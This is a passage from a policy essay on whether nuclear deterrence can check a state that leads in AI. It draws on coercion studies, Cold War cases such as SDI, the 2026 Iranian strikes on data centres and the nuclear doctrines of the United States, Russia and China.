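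China has the weakest nuclear force of the three today, with few warheads, most of which it keeps in storage. But its buildup is making the force harder to destroy, and its AI industry could help it respond to new American weapons. The essay concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China even if it won the AI race. A sudden American lead would be most dangerous in the next few years, before China finishes its buildup.

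### Acting before the deterrent is gone

A government can react before it loses its deterrent. The Perry World House volume warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead to preventive action even if such a strike were a technical fantasy. The fear would be difficult to dispel because a navy would notice nothing unusual whether its submarines were safe or a rival was secretly following all of them.

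Pimpale expects states to respond before anyone finishes the new systems. They might interfere with satellites or plan to launch as soon as their sensors report an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) argues that states are more likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces when they doubt those forces would survive. It cites a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system reported an American attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, which would leave no one to make that judgment.

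A frightened government could also attack the rival's AI program, and Pimpale thinks an attack could work only if it came early. Once the rival has trained its best systems, destroying data centers may no longer close the gap. The government would have to decide whether to attack while it had the least evidence that its deterrent was in danger. But it could still retaliate at that point, which might make it more confident that the rival would not respond with nuclear weapons.

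A government could also send its mobile launchers and submarines out of their bases within days, which would remove many of the fixed targets that make a surprise attack attractive. The rival would see these forces dispersing, and for a time it couldn't be sure whether they were preparing to survive an attack or to launch one.

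## Whether nuclear weapons protect a state from economic and political dominance

A country whose nuclear missiles and submarines are safe from attack can still lose its export markets, its allies and perhaps its political system. The theory of the nuclear revolution is mainly about conquest. It leaves open whether a country that leads in AI could get much of what conquest would bring without sending an army, and whether a nuclear threat could stop it.

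### Dominance without invasion

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage one level below a strategic monopoly, which would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries even while their nuclear deterrents still worked. Their examples of weapons that could provide this advantage are next-generation drones, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. They also expect economic power to depend on AI chips, because a country with more chips could run more AI workers.

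Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House volume, lists four advantages that enthusiasts think AGI could give a state: military and cyber power that nobody can defend against, protection from even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools that can "reprogram" an adversary's political system. The last two would leave a rival's nuclear forces intact, so they are the hardest cases for a state that relies on those forces for safety.

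The cyberweapon is an awkward example of subnuclear dominance because cutting off a whole country's electricity and water would kill many people, and a government with working missiles might use them in response. Fearon's comparison of a nuclear crisis to an auction applies to this kind of coercion as well as to invasion. A state with subnuclear dominance would therefore be safest using it slowly, secretly, or over things its rival cared less about.

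### Which losses a nuclear threat can prevent

A nuclear threat is easiest to believe when it answers a sudden attack on a country's survival by a known attacker, because the victim then has little left to lose and a clear target. Economic decline, by contrast, usually happens over years, has many causes, and may involve nothing illegal.

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) explain why nuclear threats are a poor way to make another state give something up. Nuclear weapons can destroy a disputed city but are little help in capturing it. Using them would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies, and the state making the demand rarely has enough at stake to justify these consequences. A country that had lost its car industry to a rival could not use nuclear weapons to win back its customers.

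Nuclear threats are even less suited to deterring political manipulation, because the victim may not be sure who did it or whether it changed anything. After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, the Obama administration expelled 35 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. AI could make such campaigns much more effective. Fearon concedes that nobody could do much about an AI that quickly persuaded huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted, but he considers this fanciful. He expects more distrust and division instead, which would weaken a country without giving its rival control of it.

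Economic coercion can be sudden and easy to trace to its source. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, most of which came from America, and Japan attacked within five months. A nuclear threat from a country in that position would be hard to dismiss. A senior Pakistani general has named economic strangulation as a possible reason for nuclear use.

Dividing a loss into small steps makes it much harder to deter. Suppose nuclear war is a loss of 100 and economic and political domination is a loss of 60. If domination came all at once, a government might accept up to a 60 percent risk of nuclear war to prevent it, assuming its threat would work unless it led to war. If domination came in 20 equal steps, preventing each one would be worth a risk of only up to 3 percent, and a government that ran this risk 20 times would face a 46 percent chance of war.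 The government could treat the first step, such as a lost export market, as the start of the whole series, but it would have to convince its rival that it really saw the step that way.

### A rival whose economy doubles every two years

Suppose two nuclear powers each start with an economy that produces 100 units a year. The AI leader's output then doubles every two years, growing about 41 percent a year, while the follower's grows 3 percent a year. The table shows how the leader might use its wealth and whether it would believe a nuclear threat in response.

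| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | What the leader does | Would it believe a nuclear threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 106 | Undercuts foreign companies on price | No, this is ordinary competition |
| 4 | 400 | 113 | Takes over world markets for machinery, medicines and chips | No, the follower would be expected to use tariffs |
| 6 | 800 | 119 | Buys foreign mines and ports and wins over the follower's allies | Hardly, because the sellers and allies agreed to it |
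| 8 | 1,600 | 127 | Stops vital exports until the follower gives up a territorial claim | Perhaps, if the shortages were severe |
| 10 | 3,200 | 134 | Blockades the follower's ports or shuts down its power grid | Probably, if many people were dying |
| 12 | 6,400 | 143 | Demands that the follower disarm or replace its government | Yes |

The threat only starts to be believable around year eight, when the leader is already nearly 13 times as rich as the follower. By year 11, a leader that spent 3 percent of its output on its armed forces would have a military budget about as large as the follower's whole economy. It could spend some of that on missile defenses and on finding submarines, so the follower might not keep a secure second strike. The follower's reason to act is strongest in the early years, when nobody would believe its threat.

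A careful leader could also stop at year six. It would already control the most important markets and have most of the influence it wanted, without giving its rival an obvious reason for war.

### Turning AI into power

Whether any economy could grow this fast is uncertain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that it was plausible. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he suggested that growth could reach tens of percent a year and that the leaders' economies would far outstrip the rest within a decade.

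Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing the others, without acting aggressively or breaking international norms. Once AI and robots can do most work, an economy can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, so the largest economy pulls away. But a country with a quarter of world output, like the United States today, could not outgrow everyone else if the others traded among themselves. It would first need more than half of world output, alone or with allies.

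Copying is a bigger obstacle. If American companies sold AI services to German manufacturers, for example, many of the new robots would be built in Germany, where others could learn from them. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only by making a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Such an effort would change the problem of credibility, because a rival could more easily blame a government for a campaign to keep others poor than for its companies' success.

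A more conventional model gives much smaller numbers. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a world in which AI systems work independently with one in which people use them as tools. Independent AI adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, although in some simulations the economy becomes several orders of magnitude larger by 2045. If one country gained 3.8 points over an equal rival growing at 3 percent, it would be about 44 percent richer than that rival after ten years. That would make it a stronger competitor, but it could not outspend its rival many times over.

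In the August 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes explains why AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A government would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a lower cost than the alternatives. Stokes describes five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over AI, and the political effects of the other four. The last two could hurt the country that built AGI. If its government faced mass unemployment or an AI system it couldn't control, it might have little attention left for dominating other countries.

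The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* similarly notes that the countries with the best models won't necessarily gain the most from AI. These are good reasons to expect a delay between building AGI and benefiting from it, but weaker reasons to expect the delay to last, because a sufficiently capable AI could help produce those benefits too, by designing factories and planning how to use them.

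### What nuclear threats have achieved

Compellence is the use of threats to make another state change what it is doing, and it is usually harder than deterrence. A country that threatened nuclear war unless a state leading in AI slowed its program or reopened its markets would be attempting compellence.

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others, using 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which one state, the challenger, demanded a change and threatened military force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for others. The success rate was 16 percent when only the challenger had nuclear weapons. British threats did not make Argentina leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, and American threats did not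 free the hostages in Tehran.

These figures don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant once Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for the stakes, conventional military power and other factors. They also found that nuclear challengers were about as likely as others to make a show of force, which suggests nuclear weapons did not make them bolder.

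*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) seems to conflict with this. It examines 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and finds that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. Kroenig suggests this is because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig calls the result strong and unambiguous.

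The two studies measure different things. Kroenig looked at who won a crisis, whether or not anyone had made a demand. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of the cases in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. The database counts the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, though neither had threatened the other. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Dezzani Huff and Strezhnev reanalyzed Kroenig's data and found that having weapons that could survive an attack mattered more than having more of them. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

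Sechser and Fuhrmann's approach also has a weakness, which another post on Duck of Minerva explains. It compares how often states' demands succeed without accounting for how much they demand. Suppose strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and both succeed half the time. The strong states still gain three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann did check whether nuclear states made more ambitious demands and found that they made fewer over territory or leadership. But that check covered only the subject of a demand, not its size, such as how much territory a state wanted.

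Most of the cases in both studies don't involve a nuclear threat. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found only ten threats since 1945 to use nuclear weapons unless another state changed its behavior. Three of them plausibly worked: the American threat against Japan in 1945, one during the Cuban missile crisis, and a Soviet threat against China in 1969.

Downes and Glaser argue that in most crises, governments that expect to give way do so early. Those that remain care a great deal about the outcome, and nobody can predict the winner from the size of their arsenals. A surprise threat is different because the target has not yet taken the nuclear balance into account. A nuclear threat over its exports might well surprise a state that leads in AI. But surprise mainly helps a challenger that can do much more nuclear damage than its target, and China has no such advantage over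 the United States.

The evidence therefore gives a country that is falling behind little reason to expect a nuclear threat to work. It is less informative about a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats might work when the stakes are exceedingly high, but think this is very rare. Downes and Glaser reply that it has happened before and could happen again.

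### The Soviet collapse

Between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union lost its empire and its political system, and then broke up, even though it had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell while hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops were stationed there. Germany reunited in 1990 as a member of NATO, the American-led alliance. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted this partly in return for West German money. Soviet leaders never threatened nuclear war to prevent any of these losses.

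Soviet leaders had no obvious demand to back with a nuclear threat. Polish voters, Lithuanian nationalists and Russian politicians were ending Soviet rule, and low oil prices had worsened the country's economic troubles. No foreign government had done anything that a nuclear strike could undo. Soviet leaders did sometimes use conventional force, and their troops killed 14 people in the Lithuanian capital in January 1991. That August, hard-liners trying to save the Soviet Union detained Gorbachev and took the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear launch, but the weapons were of no use to them and their coup failed within three days.

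The collapse fits Fearon's argument about conquest, since no foreign army tried to exploit it. It also shows that a state can be safe from invasion and still lose nearly everything its leaders wanted to protect.

The Soviet collapse is weaker evidence about how leaders would respond to an AI-driven decline. Most of its causes were internal, and Gorbachev was unusually reluctant to shed blood. The United States also tried not to appear responsible for it. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". A state that led in AI and openly sought its rival's collapse would give that rival someone to threaten. Dario Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" comes close to stating that aim.

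### Resisting by other means, and what rulers fear

A country can resist economic and political pressure without nuclear threats. It can impose tariffs, keep emergency supplies of medicines and chips, block foreign media platforms, or copy the leading country's technology. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, offer other countries an alternative to Chinese systems, and help American society cope with the disruption. These measures are much less dangerous than a nuclear crisis. They also reduce how much a country would lose if another became dominant, so its leaders would accept less nuclear risk to prevent that.

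They would work much better against a rival 44 percent richer than against one 24 times as rich. A country far behind could still close its borders to foreign goods and information, but it would give up much of the benefit of AI and fall further behind.

The people who rule a country may also have more to lose than the country does. A nation can recover from losing its export markets, but a ruling party that loses power may never get it back, and its leaders may go to prison or die. They might consider that as bad as conquest. Fearon thinks North Korea's Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than his enemies care about removing him, and might launch missiles if he thought he was losing it. Chinese leaders also worry about regime security, the survival of Communist Party rule, which raises the question of whether they might do something similar.

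A leader's fear of losing everything could make a nuclear threat more believable, but the threatened country would still have to be able to do what the leader demanded. Attacking another country would not stop protests at home unless that country was organizing them. AI tools for political manipulation would make foreign involvement easy to suspect and hard to disprove. A frightened government might then threaten nuclear war over unrest that its rival had not caused and could not stop.

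## What counts as a vital interest, and whether a technology can

A government that calls an interest vital is warning rivals that it would fight over its loss. Home territory and close allies have long qualified. Data centers, AI models and technological leads are newer candidates, and a nuclear threat would protect some of them much better than others.

### Ranking national interests

In *America's National Interests*, the bipartisan Commission on America's National Interests ranked interests as vital, extremely important, important or secondary. A vital interest is one the country needs to survive. Losing an extremely important one would seriously harm the country but not threaten its survival. According to the Belfer Center, the Harvard research center that helped organize the commission, the 1996 report named only five vital interests. The first two were preventing nuclear, biological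 and chemical attacks on the United States and preventing a hostile power from dominating Europe or Asia.

The 2000 edition, which Graham Allison and two others directed, ranked keeping a lead in strategic technologies, particularly information systems, in the second tier, below vital interests. The commission's members were not thinking of AI that might design its own successors, so their ranking doesn't settle where superintelligence belongs. But it does show that people who set out to rank American interests did not assume that a technological lead was vital.

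The U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, an official body that reported the same year, sorted national interests into three tiers and described the middle tier as a causal step away from survival. Most important technologies belong in that tier. A country rarely needs a technology for its own sake, but losing it may weaken something the country does need, such as its food supply or nuclear deterrent.

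In their work on deterrence, Schelling and Jervis distinguished several reasons a state might care about an interest. It may value something in itself, such as its people's lives, or for the power it brings, such as a strait or an oil field. Or it may worry about its reputation, because giving way once could invite challenges elsewhere. Schelling thought that few places abroad were worth a serious war in themselves, and that the United States had fought in Korea mainly to show that it kept its commitments.

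A government can create a reputational interest just by speaking. On October 16, 1962, the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told his advisers he should have said a month earlier that he didn't care about missiles in Cuba. But he had publicly warned the Soviet Union against them, and he thought doing nothing would increase the danger.

### Four tests

These ideas suggest four tests of whether a state would run a nuclear risk over something. The rankings start with severity, or how close the loss would bring the country to ruin or foreign control. The second test is how fast and how permanent the loss would be, because a government with years to respond can try everything else first. The political scientist Donald Nuechterlein, who ranked interests in the 1970s, separated threats to survival from threats to vital interests largely by how little time they left to respond. The third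 is whether the country can replace what it has lost, which would make the loss easier to accept. The fourth is whether the rival knows beforehand that the target is vital, because a nuclear threat can't prevent an attack without that knowledge.

A state would lose just as much whether or not others knew in advance how much it valued what was at stake. A government might value something enough to fight for it without anyone else realizing, but it would then be more likely to end up in a war that neither side expected.

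### Persian Gulf oil

In January 1980, a month after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would treat any outside force's attempt to control the Persian Gulf region as an assault on its vital interests. It would repel such an attempt by "any means necessary, including military force". Carter did not mention nuclear weapons, but the press soon reported on a Pentagon study which concluded that American forces could not stop a Soviet advance into northern Iran and might have to threaten or use tactical nuclear weapons.

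Gulf oil did well on all four tests. Carter said the region had more than two-thirds of the world's exportable oil. Japan and much of Western Europe depended on it even more than the United States did. An invader could have cut off supplies within days and would have been hard to dislodge. The American emergency reserve held roughly 100 million barrels, enough to replace about two weeks of imports. Carter had also announced the commitment publicly.

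The Soviet Union never tried to seize the Gulf, but historians have found little sign that it planned to, so Carter's declaration may have deterred nothing. His government did not rely on the declaration, and set up a rapid deployment force to give the president a non-nuclear option.

Gulf oil also became easier to replace. The United States has exported more petroleum than it imports since 2020. When Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, American forces fought with conventional weapons. The war differed from the attack Carter had in mind, since Iran is not an outside force and the United States had helped start the war. But the war shows that a president can fight over a region an earlier president called vital without using nuclear weapons.

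### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced a research program, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to build a shield against nuclear missiles. Four days later, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused the United States of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders worried that even an imperfect shield could stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike.

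The US Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, looks like the closest Cold War parallel to a bid for superintelligence, because it threatened the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union did not attack the program or threaten to. Its scientists studied cheaper ways to defeat a shield, such as decoys, extra warheads and rockets that finished burning sooner. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched a test version of an orbital weapon, which fell into the Pacific.

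Soviet leaders also negotiated. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would keep SDI in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. In February 1987, Gorbachev dropped limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and the two leaders signed one that December.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was as severe a threat as a nuclear power can face, and Soviet leaders said so from the start. But the threat would take years to develop, and the Soviets could offset it. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that scientists would need at least another decade even to learn whether the laser and particle-beam weapons could work. That gave the Soviet Union time to improve its arsenal of roughly 10,000 strategic warheads.

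If the United States needed years to turn a lead in AI into interceptors and submarine-hunting drones, China would be in a similar position to the Soviet Union facing SDI, though with fewer warheads. If China expected to lose its deterrent within months, SDI would be a poor guide to what it would do.

### Data centers, weights and leads

People who call AI a vital interest may be thinking of any of several things a country could lose. The table applies the tests to four of them.

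| What the country loses | Severity | Speed and permanence | Can it replace the loss? | Would rivals know it was vital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data center | Small for the AI program | Sudden but temporary | Yes, and other sites can take over some of the work | Only if the government had said so |
| Most of its computing power | Very large | Sudden, and could last for years | Slowly | Yes, they could hardly miss it |
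| Sole control of its best model's weights | Moderate | Immediate, and it can't get the copy back | Yes, with a newer model | Probably not |
| Its lead over a rival | Anything from minor to extreme | Usually gradual | Often | No, because nobody agrees how to measure it |

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) before the war, and about two years in the United States.

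Suppose a country leads its rival by seven months, its progress is proportional to its computing power, and its rival's pace doesn't change. Losing a data center with 5 percent of its computing power for 24 months would set it back 0.05 × 24, or 1.2 months. Losing 60 percent for the same period would set it back about 14 months, leaving it about seven months behind. Rebuilding would probably take longer after the larger loss, because dozens of sites would need chips, transformers and construction crews at once.

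Losing that much computing power would affect more than AI research. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews (2026) that data centers are critical to a nation's AI capabilities. Armed forces also use data centers. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that Amazon hosts the US military's Maven Smart System and that Ukraine runs its battlefield management system on the public cloud. A government that lost most of its data centers during a war might find it harder to fight.

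The computing base therefore comes closest to a vital interest in its own right. But its location may protect it more than the technology it contains. Schelling observed that nobody doubts a country will defend its homeland, but that it has to convince others it will defend anything abroad. An attacker who bombed dozens of sites in Texas and Virginia would have reason to fear the response to an attack on the United States, even if the sites were car factories. An American company's data center in Abu Dhabi may hold the same chips but has much less of this protection.

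Model weights are different because a thief only copies them. The owner keeps the model and loses only the advantage of exclusive access, and that loss may last only until it finishes its next model. Nuclear retaliation would not delete the copy. A government might threaten it to deter theft, but few rivals would believe that it would risk its cities over stolen weights.

A lead is a comparison between two programs, so a country can lose it without being attacked. China could end the American lead by training a better model at home. An American president who threatened nuclear war to stop this would be attempting compellence, which has a poor record. In August, the White House (2026) named AI and autonomy as one of three priority areas for battlefield dominance, but a government can prioritize something in its budget without being willing to risk nuclear war over it.

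Losing a lead could still be the most serious of the four losses if it allowed the rival to disarm the country or rule it. The vital interest would then be the nuclear deterrent or the country's independence. A government has options for defending its deterrent that it doesn't have for defending a lead, as the Soviet response to SDI showed.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

Iran has already attacked American companies' data centers. On March 1, 2026, the day after American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the attacks as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

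The disruption at first seemed limited to the region. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes a computing expert who explains that Amazon designs its services so that losing one data center is relatively unimportant, but that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity. Iran then hit Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again in April and July. In September, Amazon admitted that it could not restore some data because the damage had exceeded what its backups could withstand (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

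Iran lost data centers too. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a March 11 strike on a data center linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran, which held salary data for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guards. On April 6 an American-Israeli airstrike hit the computing center of Sharif University of Technology. Neither government gave an official reason, but the university's president said the aim was to keep Iran from achieving AI technology, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*. If he was right, it was the closest any state has come to bombing another country's AI program. Other strikes hit more than 30 Iranian universities in the same weeks, so the attackers may not have been targeting AI.

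The US government responded to the threat against its companies with a warning and conventional force. On March 31, after Iran had named 18 companies it would attack, a White House official said the military was prepared to curtail any such attacks (Polskie Radio, *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran*, 2026). By early August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers between them, according to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), which described the American attack on an Iranian data center as a response to Iran's. In July, the US also lifted its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE, which made it easier to put more American technology within range of Iran's missiles.

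The UAE invoked its right to self-defense and changed its building plans. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi would probably become a network of data centers spread around the country, and that officials were considering air defenses and putting some sites underground. The project's developer said work was progressing as planned, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE did not treat the attacks on its data centers as a separate cause for war. They were a small part of an assault that by late March included more than 2,000 missiles and drones, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran will be held accountable for attacks on civilians, infrastructure*.

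All of this fits the low ranking of a single data center, but it is weak evidence about nuclear risk. Iran, Bahrain and the UAE have no nuclear weapons. The United States was already bombing Iran, so its reaction to the data center attacks is hard to isolate. RUSI's analysts also think Iran probably didn't know whether the American or Israeli military used the sites it hit. No one has attacked a data center inside a nuclear-armed state to stop the training of a frontier model.

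Emily Harding of CSIS wants the US government to declare that it will view an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. She would leave it unclear which companies count, much as France leaves its vital interests undefined. That ambiguity might make an enemy cautious about attacking any of them. But an enemy might also hit a minor site that it thought the policy didn't cover. The president would then be in Kennedy's position, having to respond because the credibility of the promise mattered more than the site.

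### Interests that governments discover late

Skeptics object that governments often decide what is vital only after they have lost it or are about to. In January 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defense perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. When North Korea invaded in June, President Harry Truman sent troops within days. In 1981 Britain announced it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship from the waters around the Falkland Islands. When Argentina seized the islands the next year, Britain sent a fleet to retake them.

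Governments also fight over interests that few people would call vital. A US senator said in debate that the first question about any American engagement abroad should be whether it served a vital strategic interest (Congressional Record, 2000). In 1999, American aircraft had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo, although the loss of Kosovo would not have endangered the United States.

The label "vital interest" is therefore a poor guide to where a state will send its army. The tests for a vital interest do better at predicting nuclear risk. The United States fought in Korea and Britain fought in the Falklands without using their nuclear weapons, and losing South Korea or the Falklands would not have threatened either country's survival. Korea fits less well, because Truman said publicly that the use of nuclear weapons was under consideration, and his successor, Eisenhower, later hinted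 that he might use them.

For AI, the strength of the objection depends on what a country stands to lose. Governments can estimate now how much computing power they have, where it is and how long it would take to replace, so they can judge before a crisis how much an attack on it would hurt. They can't judge the value of a lead in advance, because it depends on what the rival's next system turns out to do. A president who regards a seven-month lead as a commercial advantage today could decide within a week of a breakthrough that it was vital, before any rival knew the president's view had changed.

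## Whether declared nuclear doctrines cover attacks on AI infrastructure

Nuclear-armed states publish statements of when they might use nuclear weapons. These statements, which strategists call declaratory policy, give rivals some idea of the states' thresholds. Their operative clauses don't mention data centers or AI programs, so whether they cover an attack on either depends on broader words such as "infrastructure" and "sovereignty", and on how much harm the attack does.

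The clauses also deal almost entirely with attacks. No nuclear-armed government has declared that it would use nuclear weapons to stop a rival from building a better AI system. The clauses therefore help predict how a state might respond to a strike on its own AI program, but they are poor evidence of whether it would strike a rival's.

### The American reviews

The US Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* has the broadest American wording. Under it, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. These circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on "civilian population or infrastructure", on nuclear forces and their command systems, or on the sensors that warn of an attack. An analysis from NTI, a nonprofit that works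 on nuclear risks, points out that the 2010 review also used the phrase "extreme circumstances", but in a much narrower sense. Air & Space Forces Magazine interpreted the 2018 wording as covering a debilitating cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid.

Data centers and the power stations that supply them are infrastructure in any ordinary sense. The words "significant" and "strategic" limit the clause, but the Pentagon left them undefined to keep "some ambiguity" about what would bring a nuclear response. Since the clause extends to partners, Iran's 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain hit the kind of target it describes. The United States, already at war with Iran, used only conventional weapons.

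The Biden administration kept the policy but narrowed it. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* sets a "very high bar" for nuclear use and defines the fundamental role of nuclear weapons as deterring nuclear attack. It leaves a "narrow range of contingencies" in which they might also deter other attacks with "strategic effect". It drops the earlier list of targets, so whether an attack on data centers qualified would depend on its effects on the country.

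The administration also considered and rejected both a no-first-use pledge and a declaration that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter or answer nuclear attack. It did so because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage, and some allies were particularly exposed to them.

The second Trump administration has not published a formal posture review. It began a narrower "nuclear strategy review" instead (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). In March, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a Senate committee that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good" (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026). In August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same. It isn't clear whether the 2018 wording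 or the narrower 2022 wording now applies, but both permit a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack.

The US nuclear arsenal may change more than the policy does. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, reports that the strategy review will recommend more options for limited nuclear use, which probably means more short-range, lower-yield weapons. Colby argued that a president would probably refuse to use nuclear weapons if every option would cause a catastrophe out of proportion to the dispute. If Colby is right, smaller weapons would make an American nuclear response to a major attack on infrastructure more credible, and perhaps somewhat more likely. Correll said the aim was deterrence "first and foremost", but neither official made clear whether the US might use the new weapons first or only in response to a nuclear attack.

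### Russia's conditions for nuclear use

Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack if it threatened "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. Russia lowered the threshold in November 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) now allows a nuclear response if a conventional attack creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

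The doctrine also lists more specific conditions that make nuclear use possible, and three of them could apply to an attack on computing or power:

- Russia has "reliable data" that someone has launched ballistic missiles at its territory or that of its allies.
- An adversary's actions affect critical state or military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".
- Russia has reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have taken off in a massed attack and crossed its border.

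Russia's clause on ballistic missiles doesn't specify what they carry. Radar operators can't tell whether an incoming missile has a nuclear warhead, and Russia has reserved the right to respond before it finds out. A single conventional ballistic missile aimed at a Russian data center would therefore meet the condition, though a cruise missile that did the same damage probably would not.

The infrastructure clause is narrower than the 2018 American one because it covers only what Russia's nuclear forces need to respond. But it applies to "actions" of any kind, presumably including cyberattacks. The critical-threat clause applies only if the attacker uses conventional weapons, and Russia has not said whether malicious software counts.

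Russia also comes closer than any other major power to treating a rival's technology as something nuclear deterrence should address. A separate part of its doctrine lists military risks that nuclear deterrence should "neutralize", including a rival's missile defenses and weapons in space. An American AI program that produced much cheaper interceptors would add to those risks. However, the doctrine does not list these risks, or falling behind in AI, as conditions for using nuclear weapons.

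### China's pledge and its possible exceptions

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances", and repeated the promise in a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). China says its arsenal is meant to deter other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against it. It also wants the United States, Russia, Britain and France to join a treaty against first use, which it has been proposing since 1994. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years.

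Taken literally, China's no-first-use pledge rules out a nuclear response to any non-nuclear attack, including one that destroyed every data center in the country. It doesn't rule out other responses. China says its defense policy is to strike only after being attacked, and it has a large force of conventional missiles for that purpose.

Chinese officers and foreign analysts have long debated whether China's no-first-use pledge would still apply after a conventional attack on the country's nuclear forces. Those who favor an exception argue that losing the missiles to conventional bombs would leave China as defenseless as losing them to nuclear ones. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign reporters that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired precision weapons at targets on Chinese territory. The government called this his personal view and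 reaffirmed the pledge.

A textbook that China's missile force produced for its officers in 2004 went beyond the official position by describing conditions in which China might lower its threshold for making nuclear threats, such as conventional attacks on nuclear facilities, large hydroelectric dams or major cities. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel argued in 2015 that China allows limited ambiguity about its no-first-use pledge to deter a conventional attack on its nuclear arsenal.

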